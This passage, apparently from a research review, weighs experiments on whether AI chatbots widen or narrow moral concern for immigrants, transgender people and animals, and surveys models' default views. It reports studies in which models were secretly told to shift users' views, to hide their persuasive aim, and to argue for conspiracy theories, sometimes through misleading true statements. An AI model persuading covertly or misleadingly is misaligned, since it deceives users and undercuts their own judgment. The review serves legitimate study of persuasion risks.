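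The comparison group had no conversation and went straight to the final questions. Crabtree and colleagues chose this design because an organization deciding whether to use such a chatbot wants to know how it compares with doing nothing. But it means nobody can tell how much of the effect came from moral matching, how much from any friendly talk about transgender rights, and how much from people wanting to give the answer that was plainly expected of them.

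Dropout is a bigger problem. Of the people assigned to the conversation, 12.2% left before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the others. If mostly people who disliked the topic left, the rest would look more accepting even if the chatbot had changed nobody. The effects remained after the researchers adjusted for differences they had measured, such as earlier warmth. They also calculated worst-case bounds, which show how small the effects could be if dropout had distorted them as much as possible. In that case, warmth could have fallen by 2 points, and only the intention to act would still have risen.

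Unfortunately, I trust that measure least. The chatbot had instructions to end by suggesting action. In a sample conversation, it asked whether the participant might contact lawmakers or join an advocacy group, and the participant said yes. Someone who has just said yes to a chatbot is likely to give much the same answer on a survey a minute later. The effect also nearly disappeared within a week, which suggests that it did not mean much.

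The matching was also less accurate than planned. In about nine out of ten conversations, the chatbot stressed fairness most, whatever the participant valued. It used both of a participant's two main values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. Participants whose values it matched perfectly warmed by about 5 points more than those it missed entirely, but this difference did not predict any further change a week later. The difference is also only a correlation. People who cared most about fairness got a good match automatically, and although the researchers adjusted for that, such people may differ in ways the study did not measure.

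The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations corrected exclusionary views. People who had felt colder toward transgender people gained more warmth, as they would if the conversations corrected such views. But people who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority changed their attitudes less, even though moral matching should have helped them most.

Moral matching may also succeed without widening the listener's circle of concern, because it appeals to what the listener already cares about. For example, someone who supports legal protections because medical associations recommend them may act better toward transgender people without giving their interests any more weight.

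An independent test had the same problem with dropout. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scripts that canvassers used in the original doorstep study. The software detected what a person was talking about on social media and replied with prewritten information or an account of someone else's experience. The estimated effects on prejudice were positive after adjustment, but more people dropped out of one group than the other, and the bounds that account for this difference include zero.

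### Rival ethnic groups in Afghanistan

All of these systems tried to persuade one person at a time. *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, by Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, tested an AI that facilitated group discussion without arguing for a position. In 2022, less than a year after the Taliban took power, the researchers put 128 Afghans into online groups of four. Each group had two Pashtuns, the ethnic group that has dominated Afghan politics, and two Tajiks or Hazaras. The groups spent two hours drafting a proposal on Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days drafting one on informal settlements. Participants could see each other's ethnicity but not each other's names.

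In 24 of the 32 groups, an AI facilitator sorted comments into issues, ideas and arguments for or against, and followed fixed rules to post prompts. If someone suggested cultural exchange programs, for example, it might post a question about the idea's merits. The system was much simpler than today's chatbots, and it never raised the subject of prejudice.

The researchers measured prejudice by the closest relationship a person would accept with a member of the other group, from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 with a facilitator and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 without one. Anxiety about meeting the other group also fell slightly with a facilitator but did not change without one.

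About two-thirds of the difference between the groups comes from prejudice rising where there was no facilitator. This rise could be a real effect, since earlier research in Afghanistan suggested that unsupervised contact can worsen hostility. If so, the facilitator may have done more to keep prejudice from rising than to reduce it. But the groups without a facilitator happened to start out more tolerant, and unusually low prejudice scores tend to rise on their own. By the end, the two averages differed by only 0.22 points on a seven-point scale.

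The study also had only 32 people without a facilitator, in eight groups of four. One hostile member could affect the other three, yet the analysis treated every participant as independent. Sahab and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, because they did not know whether they could run the study under the Taliban, and they recruited only English-speaking graduates aged 23 to 37. I would treat the result as little more than a reason to run a larger experiment.

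### Animals

There is even less evidence on animals. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2024) had 101 people discuss meat with GPT-4o in a short, open-ended conversation and asked them the same questions before and after. Participants' commitment to eating meat weakened, as did their beliefs that it is necessary and natural, but their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

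The pattern may reflect which beliefs a chatbot can challenge with facts. Whether people need meat is largely a factual question, and a chatbot can describe how vegetarians get their protein. "Natural" is vaguer, but it also invites claims about human history and biology that a chatbot can dispute. But a chat doesn't change what other people eat, which makes meat normal, or how meat tastes, which makes it nice. If this explanation is right, the chatbot removed some of the excuses for eating meat but left the main attractions unchanged.

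However, none of these beliefs is about animals. A person could decide meat is unnecessary after learning about its effects on health or the climate and still give a pig no moral weight. The study also had no comparison group. People who answer the same questions before and after a conversation about the topic can easily guess how their answers are expected to change.

Another weakness of before-and-after designs is that people who first give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, people's attitudes to climate change and the Black Lives Matter movement became more positive after a short chat with GPT-3, an older model, and those least convinced about climate change moved 6% toward the supportive end of the scale. Part of that shift would probably have occurred without the chat.

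*Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* describes itself as a proof of concept, and nobody seems to have followed it with a larger controlled trial. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) replaced the human participants with AI agents, which may help researchers design such a trial but cannot show how people would respond. A good trial would have to track what people eat, because stated intentions can lead to almost no change in diet, as they did with Mathur and colleagues' documentary.

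### Strangers helped by a charity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. Each participant talked with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or an AI that discussed something unrelated. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. The canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and they earned £140 an hour for taking part.

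People who had talked with the persuasive AI gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. This is the best-designed experiment discussed here, with 2,888 participants, a proper comparison conversation and similar dropout in every group. It is also the only one in which the AI changed what people did for others at some cost to themselves.

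It is unclear whether their concern had widened, because the researchers told the AI to explain concretely what donations achieve. A woman might already care about poor children but assume that £1 is too little to help. If she learns that it pays for a useful medicine, she may give the whole pound without caring about the children any more than before.

The pattern of giving fits this explanation fairly well. Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence. Much of its advantage therefore came from larger gifts by people who were donating anyway, and who already had some concern for the children.

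Pressure may also have influenced participants. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers at getting them to plan a donation and at leading them from small commitments to larger ones. But they rated it higher on everything else too, so these ratings may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Save the Children also works in Britain as well as abroad, so a donation does not prove concern for distant children.

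About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. If the first conversation had made people care more about these children in a lasting way, it would probably have had some detectable effect on the second gift.

### Facts or stories?

In three other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and people argue for one of ten positions on UK policy. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up in favor, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a person, depending on the type of persuader.

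The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. Across 13 sets of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who said they had relied mostly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

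This is hard to reconcile with the immigration experiment, where stories predicted change and information did not. The story sequence was also the best predictor of support for policies, which counts against the explanation that facts change opinions about policy while stories change feelings about people.

The choice of topics may be a better explanation. The debaters had picked the ten UK positions because they expected to argue them persuasively. In an American election year, many people have already heard the arguments about undocumented immigration and have their objections ready. The comparisons also differ. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuaders who made very different numbers of claims, while Costello and colleagues compared conversations with a single AI imitating a canvasser, which may never have offered enough facts for their quantity to matter.

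No experiment has yet settled whether chatbots reduce exclusion more with facts or with stories. That would require randomly assigning people to two versions of one chatbot, one that supplies many facts about an outgroup and another that tells stories about its members. Jeboda and colleagues told their chatbots to use arguments and avoid emotional appeals. They saw little change beyond how people classified immigrants, but they did not test a storytelling version for comparison.

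The number of claims a partner made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, a chatbot could talk someone out of a false belief about immigrants by making several false claims, and the person would feel well informed.

### How long the changes last

In the two main experiments on prejudice, the change in attitudes toward immigrants was still detectable after five weeks, while the change toward transgender people was not reliably detectable after one. The effects of stories may last longer than those of matched arguments, but the two results may not conflict. After a week, the data on warmth toward transgender people were compatible with anything from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.7, a range that includes the 2.56 points by which prejudice against immigrants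 had fallen.

It is also unclear how much of the change in attitudes toward immigrants lasted. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that the effects after five weeks were 30–40% of their original size. If 2.56 points were 30–40% of the original effect, the original would have been 6 to 9 points, far more than a d of 0.12 would normally amount to on a 100-point scale. The two versions presumably calculated the effects differently. Both found a lasting effect, but it could be anywhere from a third to most of the original.

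Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations about UK policy. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The study measured opinions about policy, not groups of people, so effects on prejudice might fade differently. Human canvassers' effects on prejudice lasted at least three or four months, but no experiment has tracked an AI's effect on prejudice for that long.

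All of these figures come from brief encounters, mostly single conversations. People who use an assistant every day might hear similar points many times, which could sustain a change or make them tired of the subject.

### What the systems had orders to do

Nearly all of these chatbots had instructions to change people's minds in a particular direction. Crabtree and colleagues told theirs to act as an expert persuader and increase support for transgender rights. The prompts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tell the model to persuade the user that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition and, if the user already agrees, to "try to get them to support it EVEN MORE". One version also forbids the model to reveal that it is trying to persuade.

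Average support can rise because a chatbot makes existing supporters more supportive, even if no opponents change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues reported separate results for people who began as opponents, which are more useful for judging whether conversations reduce exclusion.

The Afghan facilitator is the clearest exception, since it only kept the discussion going, but the evidence for it is weak. Like most research on persuaders, the other experiments show what a chatbot can do but little about what happens in ordinary use.

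The setting was also unusual because the researchers chose the topic and usually paid people to stay. Even so, about one in eight left the conversation about transgender rights early. Outside an experiment, users choose what to talk about and can stop whenever they like. Someone hostile to immigrants has little reason to ask a chatbot for a story about one, and an assistant without these instructions might not offer it.

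## Can the same systems be used to narrow concern?

Anyone who can instruct a chatbot to raise support for transgender rights can quickly rewrite the prompt to lower it. Whether the new prompt would work depends on why the original changed people's views. If people responded to the better argument, a chatbot with a weak case should mostly fail, but if they responded to whatever a fluent and patient partner kept telling them, the direction of change would depend on who wrote the instructions. Researchers could test this by giving the same model opposite instructions and randomly assigning people to talk to one version or the other.

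### Two versions of one model

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as not harming people, and the other from consequences, looking for the act that would do the most good overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they each discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged them again.

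Each group moved toward its chatbot's principle. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot were more averse to causing harm than the other group (d = 0.90), while people who had talked with the consequence-based one were more inclined to choose the best outcome (d = 0.98). When they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

The effects are several times larger than those of deep canvassing, but participants also had far more exposure, about 50 exchanges each. Philosophers still disagree about which principle is right, so nobody can say which group heard the better argument. But the principles conflict, and which one a person came to favor depended on chance.

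The scores come from a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would serve the greater good. In the other ten, a similar act would achieve much less, so both principles count against it. Let *I* be the share of acts a person rejects in the first ten and *C* the share in the second ten. The consequence score is *U* = *C* − *I*, which measures how much good results change the person's answers. The harm-aversion score is *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*), which estimates how often the person rejects harm when results don't determine the answer. Someone who rejects six of the first ten acts and nine of the second ten has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86.

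Neither score measures breadth of concern. A soldier might kill one civilian to save five comrades and care nothing about the enemy's dead. A woman who gives half her income to strangers abroad might refuse to kill anyone for any purpose. Only the soldier is willing to cause harm for a greater good, but the woman's concern is broader. Even someone who wants the best outcome overall has to decide whose interests count. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which dilemma judgments reflect broader moral concerns, but they did not measure how their participants weighed one group against another.

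Their second experiment comes a little closer. Its 274 American participants, including a comparison group that judged the dilemmas without AI, also gave their views on 11 new policies. The rule-based chatbot made people more averse to harm than the comparison group (d = 0.77), and this aversion predicted lower agreement with ten of the policies. One would allow the torture of terrorists, and opposing it could look like concern for a hated group. Another would guarantee free choice on abortion, and people disagree about whether opposing that shows more concern or less. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are anxious to avoid doing wrong prefer to leave the law as it is. That would explain the lower agreement without any change in concern, including the lower support for compulsory vaccination and a ban on private guns.

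### Ratings that drift toward the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, reports that one chatbot could make the same people both stricter and more lenient. The 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For the other four, they chatted about harmless topics such as cats and dogs, also for five minutes.

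When the chatbot tried to make acts look worse, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it tried to excuse acts, their average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Three of the eight acts involved favoring one's own, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, so more lenient ratings of these could mean less regard for outsiders. But Teng and colleagues did not report results for each act.

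The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The direction was random only for ratings of exactly 5. Basing the direction on the first rating is a serious weakness because extreme ratings tend to become milder the second time even without a chatbot (regression to the mean).

To rule out regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the undiscussed acts by whether their first rating was above or below 5, and compared each group with the discussed acts that started on the same side of 5. Right after the conversations, only the ratings of the discussed acts had changed, so regression does not explain the immediate effect.

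The claim that the effect lasted is weaker. After two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts had also fallen, and the low ones had risen slightly. Teng and colleagues argue that the persuaded ratings held steady while the others regressed. But if both sets ended lower than they began, the chatbot's lasting effect is only the difference between the two declines, which the matched tests did not measure. The main two-week comparison doesn't solve this problem, because it averages undiscussed ratings that rose with others that fell, so the changes partly cancel out.

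The chatbot also always pushed toward the middle of the scale, except when the first rating was exactly 5. Five minutes of discussion with anyone might make a person less sure of an extreme rating, whichever side the partner took. An experiment that randomized the direction for every starting rating would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of talking. It would also show whether a chatbot can make people who already judge harshly even harsher.

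### Arguing for the less inclusive side

Researchers have good reason not to test whether a chatbot can make volunteers hate a minority. Experiments on milder positions, which many people openly defend, give some idea of what the result might be.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had GPT-4o talk with Americans about whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. The chatbot used fact-checked arguments to try to move everyone to the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so it argued for restriction with opponents and against it with supporters. The average distance from the midpoint fell by roughly 10 percentage points, and a plain list of the same arguments reduced it by about as much. The experiment had no untreated group and excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement is probably regression to the mean. The average also combines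 people who became more open to restriction with people who became less open to it.

Accepting a restriction is different from becoming hostile. After the conversation, participants could share a dollar with someone who had initially taken the opposite side, and the chatbot had no detectable effect on how much they gave. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) likewise found that AI messages changed policy opinions but had weaker, less consistent effects on people's regard for their political opponents. Neither result shows how people feel about immigrants.

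The clearest comparison of the two directions is *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), in which 616 people in Britain rated on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One version was assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough, another that it had gone too far, and a third had no assigned position. A comparison group only recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to maintain its position if it was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

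| GPT-4o's assigned position | Shift compared with the recording group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" |
| None | 0.37 toward "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 toward "too far" |

Arguing the less inclusive side worked, but less than half as well as arguing the more inclusive side. An effect of 0.38 would be 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. That is about the same as the immediate gain in warmth from the chatbot that argued for transgender rights, though the questions are too different for a close comparison.

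The model argued the two sides with unequal skill, so this may not be evidence that people can tell the better argument. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it changed the subject more often and addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the other side. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's own leanings made it argue poorly that feminism had gone too far, but they add that good arguments for that position may be scarcer. A model with different leanings might argue it better.

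Compared with the version with no assigned position, the instruction to say feminism had gone too far moved opinion by 0.75 points, and the opposite instruction moved it by 0.59. The two instructions were therefore about equally powerful, and the asymmetry came from the model's starting position.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests one way narrowing might happen. It tested chatbots instructed to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues that included immigration. The chatbots made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not detectably strengthen anyone's views. If that holds more widely, it would be easier for a chatbot to make an inclusive person doubtful than to make an exclusionary person more committed.

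### Does accurate evidence favor inclusion?

One hopeful argument is that honest AI would widen concern even if nobody designed it to. Exclusionary views often rely on false claims. An honest chatbot can correct those claims when it argues for inclusion but cannot use them when it argues for exclusion, so it should be better at arguing for inclusion.

Research on conspiracy theories is a partial test, since most of these theories are false and some accuse a whole ethnic or religious group. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in them. A chatbot that was not instructed to persuade, and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered belief by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the standard persuasive version. A version that tried to persuade without evidence was much less effective.

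Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The table shows how far their belief moved on a 100-point scale.

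| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing against it. In the experiments with GPT-4o, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. Telling the models to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the theories by about two-thirds but left the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged. In 15% of conversations, the models told to be accurate did not argue for the theory at all, and belief in those cases fell by 14 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, not shown in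 the table, mostly refused to promote the theories even without that instruction, and lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it.

So accuracy can favor one side if developers design the system to be accurate and the other side depends on falsehoods. Fact-checks classed 91% of the participants' theories as false. But a claim such as "the country should admit fewer immigrants" depends both on facts and on how much weight foreigners' interests deserve, and fact-checking cannot settle the second question.

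A chatbot can also mislead without making false claims. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the models that argued for conspiracy theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot could argue against admitting refugees by describing three real crimes by refugees, or for admitting them by describing three who started successful companies, and in either case leave out how rare such examples are. Either argument could pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check, so a rule against false statements would have to cover misleading omissions as well.

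### Arguments nobody asked for

In all these experiments, people agreed to discuss a particular subject. An organization that wanted to narrow concern across a population might instead hide its arguments in an assistant that people use for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this approach with an economic policy.

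One study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on a policy whenever it came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

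Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world. Weak real-world effects limit hopes for inclusion just as much, since an assistant secretly scripted to favor refugees would presumably achieve as little as one secretly scripted against them.

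The result may not apply to moral advice, however, because covert influence may be weak mainly when the topic seldom comes up. The covert chatbot could influence users only when economic policy came up, and most people probably don't discuss that with an assistant very often. Someone who asks whether they owe anything to a refugee family next door has already raised the moral question. The chatbot in Hong Kong also hid its aim, but it had five minutes on the very question it was meant to influence, and it had an immediate effect.

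An assistant with no instructions to persuade may also have some influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a natural conversation had no detectable effect on political opinions, while telling the model to argue a side sharply increased its influence. But GPT-4o shifted opinions about feminism even when it wasn't assigned a position. A model's leanings may have more influence in a ten-minute conversation about a single contested question.

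### Telling reflection from steering

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot can also steer people without deceiving them, by presenting only the reasons on one side. People can be steered toward wider concern as easily as toward narrower concern, so the direction of a change doesn't show whether it came from reflection. Several tests might distinguish reflection from steering, but each has a weakness.

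An obvious test is whether the change survives disclosure, but telling people that they are talking to an AI isn't enough. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, labeling political messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*). Disclosure may even make people less guarded. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports experiments in which a model wrote every reply but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people are also more receptive to opposing views when they think the source is an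 AI.

Participants need to know the chatbot's aim, for example that it has been instructed to make them more lenient. Knowing this may not be enough, since Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes despite an explicit warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about preparing people in advance. A change of view that disappears when people learn the aim is suspect, though some people may reject a good argument because they resent being targeted.

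Researchers could also give people balanced arguments and see whether they reach the same conclusion. As the feminism experiment shows, a model may argue one side well and the other badly, so researchers would have to check both cases for quality as well as length. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes replacing the single chatbot voice with several personas, which could at least make disagreement visible, though personas built on one model might share its leanings. Researchers would also need to check whether a chatbot described as neutral really is. In Walter's other experiment, on American aid to Ukraine, the supposedly neutral chatbot had instructions to make people more confident in their existing views.

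A stricter test is whether people still endorse their new view after hearing the other side's reply. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to running this test. After the first conversation about a conspiracy theory, another chatbot corrected the false claims. In the experiment with safeguards removed, when the first chatbot had raised belief in the theory, the correction lowered it by 19 points, to 6 points below its level before either conversation. In the experiment with several companies' models, corrections did not reduce the effect of arguing against the theories. One would expect this pattern if only the arguments against the theories had given people good reasons to change their beliefs. But people may also favor whatever they heard last, so a test on a moral question should vary the order and ask again some days later.

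Persistence is the easiest of these to measure and probably the least informative. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. Lyu and colleagues take persistence as a sign that people had internalized the arguments, but people can internalize a one-sided case too. Their follow-up reused 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered their earlier answers. New dilemmas would show whether people could apply the principle for themselves. To test breadth of concern, researchers could have people discuss one excluded group with a chatbot and later ask them about another that the chatbot never mentioned.

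## Whose interests do the models themselves count?

GPT-4o changed people's opinions about feminism even when nobody had assigned it a position. Most people who ask an assistant for moral advice are also using one that no experimenter has told what to argue, so the weight it gives to foreigners or animals by default may affect its advice. Researchers have tried to measure these defaults with questionnaires, dilemmas and simulated jobs, and the results depend heavily on the method.

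### Where the leanings come from

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage can affect whose interests it counts. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. If most writing about pigs treats them as food, the model learns that too. Next, people or other models compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method does not favor any particular values. The result therefore depends on which answers the raters prefer. Some developers also use written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model criticizes its own answers in light of such principles, which produces new training examples.

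Developers can deliberately train a model to express more concern for animals. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on sample answers that gave animal suffering real weight wherever animals were relevant. Another model scored answers to 200 new prompts and rated the trained model as expressing more concern than the original. When asked how to set up a software project, the trained model still answered without mentioning animals.

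The wording of the training text also matters. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines which features of a text shift a model's stance, such as whether a passage about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft calls freeing it a moral duty or only mentions the animal. A model may learn the vocabulary of animal welfare without favoring the animals' interests, so the researchers tested models with pairs of answers that used mostly the same words but reached different conclusions.

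Training may also reduce models' concern for animals by accident. Developers train assistants not to claim that they are conscious, since such claims can mislead users. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training also made three small models attribute less mind to animals, and much less than people do. It had no clear effect on how much mind they attributed to humans. If models, like people, link moral standing to the capacity to feel, a model that attributes less mind to a pig may also give the pig's interests less weight.

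### What OpenAI's principles ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. As a company relies more on a model's judgment, the model's default leanings matter more.

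Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes what each value means. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. "Those affected" could include animals as well as people, but none of the five definitions in the summary mentions animals. In most places, following social norms would mean helping with a chicken recipe without commenting on the chicken's welfare.

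OpenAI has also been reluctant to let models act on their own moral vision. The overview of its *Model Spec* (2025) included the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but OpenAI explained before the latest revision that it did not want models to pursue that mission autonomously. If models obeyed or ignored instructions according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI had earlier asked models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases.

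Presenting both sides cannot settle whose interests count, because somebody still has to decide which exclusions are open to debate. Few people would object if an assistant gave both sides of whether to eat meat, but most would object if it did the same for whether an ethnic minority has any moral standing. An assistant that relied on public controversy to decide which questions have two sides would have presented slavery as one of them in the United States of 1850.

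Laukkonen and colleagues propose that AI should actively support "human and ecological flourishing", a phrase that refers to more than humans. They also want users and communities to choose what flourishing means, because an assistant with hidden values could become paternalistic. Like the auxiliary adviser, such an assistant would accept its users' views about whose interests don't count.

### What models say about animals

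In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used several tests to study how models weigh animals' interests. For the first, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write remarks a user might make, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or for goose liver, and checked them by hand. They asked 17 models whether each of the 1,003 remarks was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

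Giving the models more facts about animals would probably not close this gap, since they usually identified the speciesism but judged it acceptable. The 34% is not an error rate, though, because people disagree about whether wearing leather is wrong. The researchers also did not ask people to judge the same remarks, so the models' judgments may have been stricter than the public's.

The judgments followed Western custom fairly closely. The models condemned 49% of the remarks about fur and 28% of those about meat. Rabbits got the most sympathy and sheep the least. Newer models were not reliably stricter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30% of the remarks, while its successors Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 condemned 19% and 21%.

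Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models psychological tests that other researchers had given to Americans. In one test, two boats are sinking and there is time to save only one of them. In another, a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same disease, and there is enough medicine for only one. The question states how cognitively capable each is.

| Test | Models | American adults |
|---|---|---|
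| Speciesism Scale, from 1 to 7 (higher is more speciesist) | 1.8 to 3.3 | About 3.6 |
| One human or as many as 100 dogs or pigs | Nearly always saved the human | Favored humans, but less strongly |
| A human or an equally capable chimpanzee | No preference | Favored the human |
| A human or a more capable chimpanzee | Five favored the chimpanzee, two had no preference | Favored the human |

The models look less speciesist than people in three rows and more so in the other. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models care about cognitive capacity more than species. That would explain why they save one person over a hundred pigs, which they presumably assume are less capable, but treat a person and an equally capable chimpanzee alike. But a model might instead save the person because humans live longer or have others who depend on them. The chimpanzee questions also drew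 attention to capacity, and models might give weight to any trait a question emphasizes.

If the suggestion is right, the principle that leads these models to show concern for some animals also leads them to show less concern for some humans. Nearly all of them favored saving a human with high cognitive capacity over one with low capacity, even though both were described as equally able to suffer. People showed only a weak preference. The models might therefore give a person with a severe intellectual disability less weight than the public does, and a speciesism scale would not detect this.

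The low scores on the scale may also be misleading, because the questionnaire was probably in the models' training data and they may have learned which answers sound ethical. When the researchers had four models continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals, the responses were much less progressive. The models refused or objected 95% of the time if the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. For pigs, cows and chickens, they mostly continued in a neutral or approving way, and 19.4% of their continuations rationalized violence, compared with 0.6% for cats, dogs and dolphins. Part of this difference reflects what people normally write after such phrases, such as a recipe after a phrase about eating a chicken. But an assistant would also encounter the subject through phrases like these in ordinary use.

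### What models do about animals

Newer models have been tested on decisions that affect animals, rather than asked for their opinions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. For example, a user who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville could be booked into a bullfight or a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the ten, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 19% of the time.

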